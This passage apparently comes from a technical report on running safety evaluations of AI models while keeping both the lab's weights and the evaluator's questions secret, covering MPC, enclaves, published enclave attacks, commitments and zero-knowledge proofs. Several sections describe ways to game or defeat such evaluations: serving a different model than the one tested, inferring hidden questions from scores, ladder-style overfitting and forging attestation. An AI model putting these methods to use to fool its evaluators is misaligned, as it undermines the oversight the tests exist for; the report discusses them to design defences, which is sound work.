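The choice of model also meant that little was at stake. Google described Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the fastest and cheapest of the 2.5 family when it made the model generally available in July 2025, and customers had been using it for about a year by the time of the test. The label "frontier class" therefore somewhat overstates the model's standing. A lab has more reason to worry about an unreleased model that is expensive to train and might have dangerous abilities, and an evaluator has more reason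 to test it.

Size alone is probably not the main obstacle to testing such a model. McCann-Sayles and Verma have run an open model with 744 billion weights on eight confidential GPUs. But their test didn't involve a lab's proprietary inference code, which caused trouble even with a small Gemini model on one GPU. Trask and colleagues plan to try clusters next, where Google would have to get its software working across many machines and AVERI would have more code to check.

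The type of test was also fairly easy to run. In the version of AILuminate that Ghosh and colleagues describe, each item is a single prompt with a single answer, so the enclave doesn't have to support long conversations or tools. AVERI worked only from the model's written answers, while a separate trial by the think tank Pour Demain covered white-box access. Isaac and colleagues expect double-blind tests to be most useful for cybersecurity and for government evaluations, which often need more than a list of prompts.

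The human effort may be harder to reduce than the computing time. Trask and colleagues consider legal agreements and code review the main bottleneck. They don't say how many hours these took, but their report has thirty authors from five organisations, and OpenMined also thanks Google's security, legal and engineering staff. The 2026 report lists the padlock that participants asked for in 2024 as a long-term goal.

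This effort will matter more if outside testing becomes routine. MINT reports that from January 2028, an Illinois law will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits. A lab and an evaluator that have worked together once can presumably reuse their contracts and much of the software already reviewed. They would still need to review the inference code whenever the lab changed it, including the proprietary functions that AVERI had to accept unread.

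## Whom must each side still trust?

With both MPC and enclaves, each side still relies on other parties to keep its secrets, and those parties differ by method. The table lists the parties that could expose a secret, assuming the cryptography is sound and the software works as intended.

| Route | Who could expose the questions | Who could expose the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Two-party MPC, semi-honest security | A lab that breaks the protocol | An evaluator that breaks the protocol |
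| Two-party MPC, malicious security | Nobody | Nobody |
| Homomorphic encryption | Nobody but the evaluator, who holds the key | An evaluator that sends malformed data |
| MPC with a dealer | The dealer and the lab together | The dealer and the evaluator together |
| MPC with a third server | The third organisation and the lab together | The third organisation and the evaluator together |
| Enclave in an independent cloud | The cloud operator, with a chip maker's help or through a physical attack | The same |
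| Enclave in the lab's own cloud, with the lab verifying the attestation | The lab alone | Anyone who breaks into the lab's cloud |

The table covers only secrecy. With homomorphic encryption, for example, a cheating lab can't read the questions, but it can ignore them and send back an encrypted score it chose itself.

### Would the two sides follow the protocol?

Das and colleagues found that 55 of the 62 systems they reviewed assume semi-honest parties. Whether a lab fits that assumption depends on what the evaluator is worried about.

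The assumption is fairly reasonable for keeping the questions secret. The most likely leak is an accident, and under MPC, someone at the lab would have to alter the software deliberately to learn the questions.

The semi-honest assumption is harder to defend for the score. A bad safety result could delay a product, and under semi-honest security the lab can improve the result by changing one number in its last message. Trask and colleagues cite a finding that one frontier lab tested 27 private versions of its model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and then published the one that scored best. That is very different from falsifying messages in a protocol, but it suggests how much a lab can value a good score.

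The evaluator may not be semi-honest either. It might gain attention or funding from an alarming result, and an intruder in its systems might want the weights. A proof of semi-honest security doesn't limit what an evaluator could learn by sending messages that the protocol doesn't allow. Since frontier weights are worth far more than most test sets, the lab may have the stronger reason to insist on malicious security.

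Das and colleagues describe the overhead of malicious security as substantial. Each party has to repeat its arithmetic on the tags described earlier, which roughly doubles that part of the work. The preparation work grows by more, because the triples also need tags and the parties have to check that nobody corrupted them. The comparisons inside softmax and the other non-linear functions also need protection.

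Suppose all this made a run ten times slower, a round number chosen for illustration. A 70-billion-weight model is projected to answer 500 multiple-choice questions in 16 hours under SIGMA, so the same questions would take about a week. An evaluator might accept that for an important test. Long written answers were already impractical under semi-honest security.

### Dealers, third servers and landlords

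Most of the systems in the review involve only two sides. Das and colleagues count 27 two-party systems and 16 with a client and a server, compared with 6 that have several servers and 6 that have a helper. But the most promising speeds for large models come from systems with outside help, such as SIGMA, which uses a dealer, and PUMA, which uses a third server. Das and colleagues attribute the main improvement in five of the 62 papers mostly to a change in assumptions, such as a weaker adversary or an additional trusted party.

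A dealer who keeps quiet learns nothing about the questions or the weights, but can still make the result wrong. In the earlier example, the dealer handed out shares of $a=12$, $b=30$ and $c=57$. If $c$ had been 58, the parties would have computed the product of 5 and 7 as 36 instead of 35, and in a protocol without tags neither would have noticed.

Collusion is harder to detect than a wrong triple because a dealer or third server can pass its masks or shares to one side outside the protocol. The two sides therefore have to rely on the helper's reputation and contract, as they would with a human custodian, although an honest helper never sees the secrets.

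Both sides may also have to trust the company that owns the machines. In the trials by Rajore and colleagues and by Soin and colleagues, both halves of the protocol ran on rented servers. If the lab and the evaluator rent from the same cloud operator, that operator could read the weights on one machine and the questions on the other, however good the protocol is.

The need for bandwidth makes this more likely by pushing the two sides towards the same data centre. They can both use it without renting machines from the same company if each brings its own hardware, keeps it locked up and runs a cable to the other's. That would cost more than renting, but it preserves the main advantage of two-party MPC, that neither side has to rely on an outsider.

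### The chip maker and the host

With an enclave, both sides have to trust the same few companies. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), using AMD's version means trusting that AMD built the chip without a backdoor, keeps its root keys secure and issues authentic certificates. Both sides must also trust that the firmware of the chip's security processor has no exploitable flaws. The authors work at a confidential-computing company, but they acknowledge that the technology replaces trust in many parties with trust in one.

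A large model also needs a GPU, so each side must also trust NVIDIA. Schambach and colleagues describe two NVIDIA services that the verifier consults when it checks a GPU. One reports whether NVIDIA has revoked a certificate, and the other supplies the measurements that genuine firmware should produce. If the second service supplied wrong measurements, altered firmware could pass the check.

Enclaves are designed to resist the hosting company's hypervisor, the software that runs and manages virtual machines, but they depend on the same company not to attack the hardware physically. Asad and colleagues state openly that users distrust the company as hypervisor operator but trust it as physical host.

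Attacks published since 2025 show that Trask and colleagues overstate the guarantee. They argue that a cloud provider would have to collude with the chip maker to break it, and that even a provider that physically inspected the memory couldn't recover readable data.

### Attacks on enclaves since 2025

Three physical attacks became public in 2025. The first two worked only on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory, while the third, TEE.fail, works on the newer DDR5, as SecurityWeek reported.

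| Attack | Access needed | What it exposed | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Physical access to a DDR4 server | A signing key from SGX, Intel's older enclave design | Intel: out of scope |
| Battering RAM | Physical access to a DDR4 server | Secrets in enclave memory | Intel: out of scope |
| TEE.fail | Physical access to a DDR5 server and control of its operating system | Intel attestation keys; signing keys inside an AMD virtual machine | Intel and AMD: out of scope |

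TEE.fail matters most for AI evaluations because it affects the kinds of enclave that protect whole virtual machines. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) put the price of the equipment at under $1,000, where earlier work had cited about $170,000. They extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine with fully trusted, up-to-date status, which let them sign valid reports for software running without protection. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running GPU work unprotected, by presenting a report from a different computer.

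An attacker who steals an attestation key from one server could use it to pass off another server as a genuine enclave. An evaluator would be fooled even if it checked the signature correctly.

Intel's notice *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research covers its 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors. TDX, which protected the Gemini test, runs on these processors. Intel repeated its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD plans no mitigations for the same reason, according to its notice *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). NVIDIA had known about the findings since June 2025 and acknowledged them, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*.

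A quick repair is unlikely. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated it can't fix the memory encryption with a software update to existing processors. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

AMD addresses some physical attacks. It declined to act on a separate report about physical memory aliasing, but AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists mitigations from December 2025 for a flaw that also requires physical access. AMD's current firmware also checks the memory for one kind of tampering at startup and includes the result in the attestation report.

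Other recent attacks don't require physical access to the machine. These are a more basic failure, because enclaves are supposed to keep out a hostile operator's software. Tom's Hardware describes Fabricked, a 2026 attack that lets a malicious cloud host read and change the memory of protected virtual machines on AMD servers and forge their attestation reports. The researchers reported a 100% success rate.

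*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP. The attack extracts the secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys, which lets an attacker forge attestation reports. Intel (2026) disclosed a high-severity flaw in August that affects TDX on some Xeon 6 processors, and released updates for it.

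Updates help only if the evaluator requires them. The attestation report includes the chip's firmware version, so an evaluator can refuse to send its questions to a machine below a chosen version. This may not be enough for Milan, since, as the paper's title suggests, a machine can prove that it is up to date and still be insecure. It is safer to refuse that generation of chips.

### When the lab also runs the cloud

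In the Gemini test, Google owned the model, ran the cloud and verified the attestation. A model owner could benefit from seeing the questions. A cloud operator has physical access to the server and controls the hypervisor. An attestation verifier can tell the evaluator that an invalid report is valid. When three companies hold these roles, cheating usually requires at least two of them to cooperate, but a company that holds all three can cheat alone.

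Verification is the easiest role to separate. Ideally, according to Trask and colleagues, each participant checks the signatures and measurements itself rather than relying on another participant's verdict or a central service. An evaluator without the expertise to do this could pay an independent auditor. The lab could then no longer approve a false report.

A lab that had used a physical attack to obtain a genuine attestation key could sign a false report that would pass every check, even if an independent party did the checking. To deal with this, the two sides would have to move the test to a host that is independent of the lab.

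If an independent host runs the server, the evaluator no longer has to worry that the lab will open it. But the lab has to let its weights leave its own infrastructure, and the host could use a physical attack to get the weights as easily as the questions. The host also has to be independent in practice. A cloud company that owns part of the lab, or earns much of its revenue from it, has a reason to favor the lab. If the evaluator hosted the server itself, the lab would have to trust the evaluator not to open it.

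Both sides also need to know that the enclave is in the independent data centre. They can't confirm this from ordinary attestation, which identifies the chip and the software but not the organisation that manages the machine, so someone could present a server in their own office as one in a guarded facility.

Sakurai's proposal adds a second certificate, for which the hosting organisation reads and signs the unique identification number of each processor it owns. During attestation, the verifier compares the number on this certificate with the one the chip maker vouches for. A mismatch means the report came from some other machine. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds in tests on Intel hardware. The organisation can revoke a certificate itself if it sells a machine or suspects tampering.

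The chip makers have their own versions. AMD offers cloud providers a special signing key that ties a report to the provider, and Intel lets a platform's owner sign a certificate for it. Each version works only with its maker's processors. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) instead relies on a separate security module to show that a virtual machine is running in a known data centre. Sakurai objects that such modules have also had security flaws and are slower, at roughly 300 to 550 milliseconds per report.

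These schemes do little for an evaluator whose test runs in the lab's own cloud. The certificate would confirm that the machine belongs to the lab, which is what worries the evaluator. Sakurai's threat model explicitly excludes attackers with physical access to the hosting organisation's machines.

### Cryptography after the findings of late 2026

We have so far assumed that the cryptography itself is sound, but two sets of findings from November and December 2026 mean we need to examine that assumption.

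On 2 December, three US agencies announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes their statement that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The next day, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told reporters that the discovery was new and valid, but declined to name the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

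On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that each had found mathematical weaknesses, rather than software faults, while testing unreleased models. They said the findings don't affect the US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies are withholding their methods.

These statements establish that some deployed cryptography is weaker than experts had believed. They don't reveal which algorithms are affected, how much computing an attack takes, or whether the weakness lies in signatures, key exchange or something else. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) points out that the 3 December statement from NIST, the US standards agency, also names no algorithms and gives no technical details.

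The US National Security Agency also told operators of sensitive networks to remove several encryption methods, including some widely used to secure websites. These methods weren't approved for government use, so their inclusion doesn't mean they are broken.

Only a small group knows what is affected, but outsiders can still work out what would happen if a given component failed. TLS, the standard protocol for encrypted internet connections, carries the data in every arrangement described here.

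| Component | What it relies on | What a break would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Public-key signatures | Forged reports from then on |
| TLS connections | Key exchange and signatures | Reading recorded traffic, including old traffic; impersonation from then on |
| Secret shares | Random numbers | Nothing, if the numbers are truly random |
| Triples made without a dealer | Oblivious transfer or homomorphic encryption | Recovering the masks |
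| Homomorphic encryption | Mostly structured lattices | Reading the encrypted questions, including old ones |

AMD processors sign attestation reports with ECDSA P-384, an elliptic-curve signature scheme. Someone who could forge these signatures could imitate an enclave without stealing a key from any machine. But the forgery has to happen before the evaluator sends its questions. If researchers broke the scheme in 2028, forged reports would not expose a test completed in 2026.

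Key exchange is different because an eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later. Traffic to an enclave contains the questions and, if the lab sends its model in from outside, the weights. Ordinary test questions and old models lose much of their value in a few years, but questions about biological weapons or based on classified knowledge may stay sensitive for decades.

A break in TLS could also expose the secrets in MPC with a dealer, even though secret sharing doesn't depend on any mathematical problem being hard. In the earlier example, the parties opened the masked weight, 94. An eavesdropper who decrypted only that exchange would not learn the weight, but one who had also recorded and decrypted the dealer's messages could add the shares of $a$, 70 and 43, to get 12 modulo 101. Then $94+12=106$, which is 5 modulo 101, the secret weight.

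The lab and the evaluator can already protect their connections by choosing post-quantum key exchange. The NCSC's technology chief said that about 70% of UK internet traffic has post-quantum encryption. A connection can combine an older method with a post-quantum one, so that an attacker has to break both to read the traffic. Attestation is harder to upgrade, because the signature scheme depends on the chip, its firmware and the manufacturer's certificates. An evaluator has to wait for chip makers to provide post-quantum attestation.

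The other findings concern lattices, grids of points in many dimensions that give rise to hard mathematical problems. On 30 November, Anthropic published research that includes a theoretical quantum attack on lattice cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI say that the weaknesses they announced in December are unrelated to it. The NCSC concluded that the research doesn't threaten post-quantum cryptography and advised organisations to keep to their existing timetables (Woollacott, 2026, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*).

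That reassurance covers the post-quantum standards and doesn't automatically extend to homomorphic encryption. The common homomorphic schemes also use structured lattices, but with different settings, because they need room for the noise that builds up during a calculation. An attack that leaves the standards safe could in principle weaken some of these schemes, and hybrid systems such as BOLT and BumbleBee would share the problem. Any such attack would need a large quantum computer, so the immediate risk is to data that is recorded now and could be decrypted later. Before sending questions that must stay secret for decades, an evaluator would want cryptographers to assess the exact settings its system uses.

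## How does each side know that the right model and the right test were used?

A lab and an evaluator can follow an MPC protocol and still get a worthless score. The protocol guarantees a correct calculation on whatever inputs the two sides supply, but as Yao pointed out, it can't stop either side from supplying the wrong ones. The lab could enter a version of its model tuned to refuse anything suspicious, then sell a different one. The evaluator could enter badly written questions, a wrong answer key or a selection meant to make one lab look bad. Each side sees only the score, so neither is likely to notice that the other's input was wrong.

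Enclaves have the same problem. An attestation identifies the software in the enclave, but it doesn't cover data that the two sides upload later unless that software also measures the data.

### Fixing the inputs in advance

Each side can start by publishing a commitment, a cryptographic value that fixes a piece of data without revealing it. One simple way is to attach a long random number to the data and hash the two together. The owner can later open the commitment by revealing the data and the random number, and anyone can recompute the hash to check them. Finding different data with the same hash is not feasible. Without the random number, a lab that suspected a particular question was on the test could check by hashing its own copy and comparing the results.

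The lab needs only one commitment for the weights, since it never intends to reveal them. The evaluator needs a separate commitment for each question and its reference answer, so it can open one without opening the rest. The evaluator should also commit to the grading rule, because changing the rule can alter the score as much as changing the questions.

A commitment alone doesn't show that the committed data went into the calculation. This is easy to check in an enclave because the program inside can read both inputs. It hashes them, compares the hashes with the published commitments, and runs the evaluation only if they match.

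Under MPC, no machine holds both inputs in readable form, so each side has to give a zero-knowledge proof that the shares it enters add up to the data it committed to. This proof reveals nothing else about the data. Rajore and colleagues propose such a proof for the evaluator's questions, and the lab could give one for its weights. These proofs are enough if the protocol is secure against malicious parties, but under semi-honest security the lab could still change the total at the end.

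Proving the hash of a large model probably wouldn't take prohibitively long. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports 2.8 microseconds for part of the proof of one step of the hash function BLAKE3, where each step processes 64 bytes. At that rate, this part of the proof would take about 50 minutes for 70 GB of weights. The other parts, which Solberg has not yet measured, would add to that time.

### An audit inside an enclave

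Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that uses enclaves to check the hashes. Their design has three steps:

1. If the full model is too large for the audit, the lab loads it into an enclave that makes a smaller version by storing each weight less precisely. The enclave signs a statement linking the hashes of the two versions.
2. The lab loads the model into a fresh enclave, and the evaluator loads the questions and the audit code. The enclave runs the test and releases one aggregate result. It also signs a statement linking that result to the hashes of the model, the code and the questions, and publishes the statement in a public log.
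3. The lab serves customers from another enclave, which reads the log, hashes the model that the lab loads and stops if the hashes don't match. Each reply comes with a signed record linking it to the model, the customer's prompt and the audit result.

The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPU, so the researchers used a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights stored at 4 bits each. They sent it 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks, including MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

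| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU, 16-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The enclave slowed the model by about 10%, but it roughly doubled the cost because it required a larger machine. Each token cost about 48 times as much as on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues report 21.7 times, but that figure matches the ordinary four-core machine. Most of the gap comes from running a language model without a GPU, so the confidential GPUs now available should remove much of it.

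The signed statement from the optional first step shows that the small model came from the large one, but not that the two behave alike, and faster hardware won't fix this. On MMLU, the 16-bit model scored 7.5 points higher than the 4-bit model in the enclave, although the two runs also differed in how much text the model could take in. If a lab audits the small model and sells the large one, its customers are relying on a score from a different model.

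Schnabl and colleagues also suggest repeating the audit on several manufacturers' enclaves, so that people can choose which result to trust. Repeating it makes a false result harder to pass off as genuine but a leak more likely, because breaking any one enclave would expose the weights and the questions.

Trask and colleagues don't mention a public commitment to the weights in the Gemini test. Without one, outsiders can't tie AVERI's findings to a particular set of weights or check whether Google later changed them.

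### Proving the whole calculation

A zero-knowledge proof can also cover the whole test run. The lab runs the committed model on the questions and proves that the answers came from that model. Anyone can check the proof later without trusting a chip maker. But the lab has to see the questions to make the proof, so on its own this method suits public tests, or hidden tests that the evaluator is willing to retire after one use.

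Many of these systems use a technique called sumcheck, which tests a claim about a long sum at a random point. Suppose a model has two weights, 5 and 9, and a question consists of the numbers 7 and 2. Working modulo 101 again, the lab claims that $5\times7+9\times2=53$. It draws a line through the weights, $w(t)=5+4t$, which equals 5 at $t=0$ and 9 at $t=1$. The question gives the line $x(t)=7-5t$ in the same way. The lab then multiplies the two lines and sends the evaluator the result:

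$$g(t)=(5+4t)(7-5t)=35+3t-20t^2$$

The evaluator checks that $g(0)+g(1)=35+18=53$. It then picks a random point, say $t=10$, and the lab opens its commitment there to show that $w(10)=45$. This requires a more elaborate commitment than a plain hash. The evaluator calculates $x(10)=58$ from the question. The product of 45 and 58 is 85 modulo 101, which matches $g(10)$.

If the lab had claimed a different total, it would have had to send a different $g$. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so the check would miss the false total for at most 2 of the 101 possible choices. Real systems choose from far more numbers and repeat the step to handle sums with billions of terms. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that for functions such as softmax, the lab instead proves that each input-output pair appears in an agreed table.

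In this simple form, the proof reveals the weights, because the evaluator can work them out from $g$ and the question. A zero-knowledge version hides such values with random masks. Sable, Solberg's system, doesn't yet do this, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal a model's weights.

### From toy models to 400 billion weights

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system for proving test results. The system converts a model into a set of equations, proves each answer separately and attaches the same hash of the weights to every proof. The lab can publish all the answers, or add another proof that counts the correct ones and reveals only the score.

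The paper's largest language model was a nanoGPT with only 250,000 weights. Proving one token took 2,781 seconds and required a 219 GB key, though checking the proof took less than three seconds. At that speed, proving 500 one-token answers would take 16 days.

Proofs have become much faster since then. *ZKTorch* (2025) proved a run of GPT-2 in 599 seconds, compared with 3,601 for an earlier system on the same hardware. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which is designed for audits, proves that a committed model reaches a stated result on inputs the auditor chooses, and the lab can reuse one commitment for every audit. The table also includes zkLLM (2024) and FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026.

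| System | Model size (weights) | Proving time | Hides the weights? | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nanoGPT example | 250,000 | 46 minutes for one token | Yes | South and colleagues |
| ZKTorch | 117 million | 10 minutes for one run | Yes | *ZKTorch* |
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 13 minutes for 2,048 tokens | Yes | Xia and colleagues |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | 131 seconds for 512 tokens | Yes | Xia and colleagues |
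| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No | Solberg |
| FlashProve | 401 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens | Yes | Solberg |

These systems ran on different hardware and prove somewhat different things. The zkLLMPoT time is the sum of separate measurements of the model's operations on synthetic data. FlashProve's model is a mixture of experts that uses only about 16 billion of its weights for each token, and the time in the table is an average over batches of 24. By default, each FlashProve proof covers one token, the model's top choice after a passage of text. A multiple-choice question needs only one such proof, so 500 questions of 1,024 tokens each would take about 77 minutes on one H100.

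Sable and FlashProve both prove the output of an integer version of the model, because rounding in floating-point arithmetic can vary with the hardware and the batch. Sable's integer version of its 32-billion-weight model chose the same top token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. FlashProve's top token differed from the original's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. A lab would have to serve the integer version to its customers or show that the differences don't affect safety.

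*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) avoids the conversion by checking random samples of the ordinary calculation and allowing for rounding errors. Under the default settings, a lab could skip just under half of the computation without being caught, and stricter settings require more samples. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) also checks only part of the calculation. Committing to a run with this method takes 5.8 milliseconds, whereas zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove a run of Llama-2-7B. However, the lightweight proofs include some of the model's weights.

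### Is it the model that customers get?

Even a perfect proof ties a score only to a committed model, and customers' requests may go to a different one. South and colleagues describe a "Volkswagen scenario", in which a company fine-tunes a model for safety, reports its test results, and then serves the original model because it performs better. Song lists less obvious substitutions, such as switching to a smaller model when servers are busy, storing the weights at lower precision, or reducing how much the model reasons.

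A product also includes more than its weights. The lab may add a system prompt (hidden instructions that precede each conversation) and filters that block some requests and answers. Testing the weights alone can make the product look more dangerous than it is, while testing with the filters on can make it look safer than it will be after the lab relaxes them. The lab should therefore commit to the whole configuration, including the system prompt, the number format and the filters. Song's design covers most of this but leaves out external filters, which would need a separate commitment.

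A lab can give customers the most direct evidence that they are getting the tested model by serving them from an enclave, as in the third step of Attestable Audits. Each reply then comes with a record that the customer can check, provided that the enclave also measures the system prompt and filters. The lab would have to run its service on confidential hardware, and the evidence would cover only the requests that went through that hardware.

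South and colleagues suggest an alternative in which a customer or regulator can challenge a reply after receiving it, and the lab must prove that the committed model produces that reply. If a lab used another model for 10% of its replies, the probability that 50 random challenges would all miss the substitution is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.005. This assumes that the committed model could not have produced the same replies, and that the lab has to record any random numbers it used to choose the words. As South and colleagues acknowledge, a successful proof shows that the lab has a model that can give this reply, but not that it used that model at the time.

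A less demanding option is to store a fingerprint of the model's internal activations with each reply. *TOPLOC* needs only 258 bytes for every 32 tokens and detected every change of model, prompt or precision in its tests. According to MATS, a research mentoring programme, a method called Activation-DiFR can detect weights cut to 4 bits almost perfectly from two tokens. Song points out that the checker needs the weights, the full prompt and the random seed. An outside evaluator doesn't have these, but an enclave containing the committed model could make the comparison for them.

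As a simple check of its own, the evaluator can also send some harmless public questions to the product through the ordinary API, then mix them in with the hidden ones. The protocol reports a second total, which is how many of these public questions the tested model answers the same way as the product. The lab can't read the questions, so it can't treat these differently. Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* that private inference can make it possible to check which model a provider runs with little overhead.

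A low match would be a warning sign, as long as the evaluator allowed for normal variation in the product's answers. A high match would be weaker evidence that the models are the same, since a model tuned to refuse dangerous requests might answer harmless ones exactly as the original does.

None of these checks can detect when a lab trains its model to do well on a known type of test and then serves that same model to everyone. South and colleagues acknowledge that such a model would pass every check in their system.

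### Checking the quality of a hidden test

A lab that receives a bad score may reasonably question whether the test items were sound. Rajore and colleagues propose an audit to check this. The evaluator first commits to every question and answer, then an auditor picks 100 of them at random, and the evaluator opens those commitments so the auditor can check each item. The test passes only if all 100 are sound.

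If a share $s$ of the items is sound, the chance that $\kappa$ random items all pass is about $s^\kappa$. For a test in which fewer than 95% of the items are sound, this chance is below

$$0.95^{100}\approx0.006.$$

The chance of missing every faulty question is lower still for a short test, because the auditor doesn't pick the same question twice. If 25 of 500 questions are faulty, that chance is about 0.003.

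The evaluator provides this assurance by revealing 100 questions, a fifth of a 500-question test. If an independent auditor checks them and keeps them secret, the evaluator can still use them, but more people could leak them. If the lab checks them itself, the evaluator has to retire them. Revealing only 59 would keep another 41 hidden, but a test in which 5% of the questions were flawed would then pass the check about 5% of the time.

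The audit is also very strict. A test in which 99% of the items are sound would pass only 37% of the time, and the flaws that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified suggest that few real tests reach 99%. An auditor could allow a few faults, but would then have to open more items to be equally sure.

The commitments prevent the evaluator from cheating in two ways. Without them, the evaluator could wait for the auditor to pick 100 item numbers and then write good questions for those numbers. It could also pass the audit with a good test and then use a worse one in the evaluation. To prevent this, the evaluator gives the same commitments to the auditor and the lab, and an enclave or a zero-knowledge proof confirms that the evaluation used the committed questions.

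A test can be biased even if every question is sound, for example if too many questions cover a topic where one lab's model is weak. The auditor can judge the balance of topics from the random sample. Rajore and colleagues also point out that a program can check the entire test under MPC or in an enclave and reveal to the auditor only whether the test passed. Such a program could count the questions on each topic or look for duplicates.

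### Disputing a hidden question

Any audit based on a sample will miss some errors. A lab can point to a faulty question in a public test, but in a double-blind evaluation it doesn't know the questions or which ones its model failed, so it has to ask an independent reviewer to look for errors.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes a procedure for a similar problem, in which a funding agency uses an AI model to score applications against a secret rubric. An enclave signs a record linking the application, the model, the rubric and the score, and an appeals body can use this record to check that the agency followed its declared procedure. Bicakci stresses that the record can't show whether the score was fair. In a safety test, a similar record could show whether the evaluator used the answer key it had committed to, but a person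 would still have to decide whether the key was correct.

The reviewer needs the question, the reference answer and the model's reply. An enclave could encrypt them with the reviewer's key before it shuts down. Under MPC, the two sides could keep their shares and send them to the reviewer only if there was a dispute. The two sides would have to agree on this before the test, because an enclave normally deletes everything afterwards.

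They should also agree on how to correct the score for faulty questions. The review should cover the correct answers as well as the failures, because dropping only failed questions can only raise the score. Suppose a model answered 45 of 60 questions correctly, and the reviewer finds that 4 of the 15 it failed were faulty. Dropping those 4 raises the score from 75% to 80%. But if the same proportion of the other 45 is faulty, the reviewer should drop 12 of those too, which leaves 33 correct answers out of 44, or 75% again.

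When the evaluator retires a test, it can open the commitments so that anyone can look for errors. It can't do this for questions that would be dangerous to publish, so the reviewer's decision on those may have to be final.

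## What can still leak when the questions and weights stay hidden?

MPC and enclaves protect both sides' inputs but not the output, because the test is meant to release a result. The lab and the evaluator therefore have to work out for themselves how much that result reveals.

### How much information is in a score?

An exact score on a 1,000-question test can take 1,001 values, so it carries at most $\log_2 1001\approx 9.97$ bits of information. A list that marks each answer right or wrong can carry up to 1,000 bits. These limits add up when the lab has several versions of its model tested on the same questions.

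| What the lab receives | Limit for one run | Limit for 50 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 1 bit | 50 bits |
| Score rounded to the nearest 5 points | 4.4 bits | 220 bits |
| Exact score | 10 bits | 498 bits |
| Exact scores for five topics of 200 questions each | 38 bits | 1,913 bits |
| A mark for every question | 1,000 bits | 50,000 bits |

The real leak is smaller than these limits, because a score mostly reflects how good the model is, which the lab already roughly knows. Even at the limits, a few scores would hold far too little information to reveal the text of the questions. If good compression reduced each question to 300 bits, the whole test would be 300,000 bits, and the lab would need at least 30,000 exact scores to reconstruct it.

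A lab can use scores to learn about the hidden questions. Suppose it submits a second version of its model, altered to give a wrong answer whenever a question mentions anthrax. If the score falls from 750 to 738, the lab knows that anthrax comes up in 12 of the questions the original model answered correctly. The evaluator can make this impractical by allowing only a few runs, but the lab then has fewer chances to check whether it has fixed a problem.

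Some scores reveal more than a count does. *Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* (2021) shows that a single log-loss, which measures how confident a model was in the correct answers, can reveal an entire answer key. For example, a model could answer three true-or-false questions by giving "true" a probability of 2/3, 4/5 and 16/17. If the correct answer is "false", the loss on these questions is higher by 1, 2 and 4 bits respectively. The eight possible answer keys produce eight different totals, so the total identifies the key.

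Adding noise to the score may not stop the attack. *Reconstructing Test Labels from Noisy Loss Functions* (2021) extends this kind of attack to scores with errors up to a known bound. Reporting the loss to only two or three digits is a better defence, because a short number can't encode a long answer key, though the evaluator loses some ability to detect small differences between models.

The evaluator could also keep the score from the lab altogether. That would stop this leak, but the lab couldn't fix a danger it hadn't heard about, and the evaluator couldn't publish the result.

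### Overfitting to questions the lab has never seen

A lab can also tune its model to a hidden test without knowing any of the questions. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) demonstrates this with an attack on competition leaderboards. The attacker submits many random sets of answers, keeps those that happen to score above average, and combines them by majority vote.

For example, if 200 sets of random answers are submitted to a test of 1,000 true-or-false questions, about 100 will score above 50%, with an average of about 51.3%. A majority vote among those sets on each question adds up their small advantages. The combined answers would score about 60% on this test and 50% on any other.

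Blum and Hardt had in mind competitions where entrants could see the questions and only the answers were secret, but the attack doesn't require seeing the questions. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) built random "routers", programs that send each prompt to one of two language models. A router always sends the same prompt to the same model, so a majority vote among routers works even if the attacker never sees a prompt.

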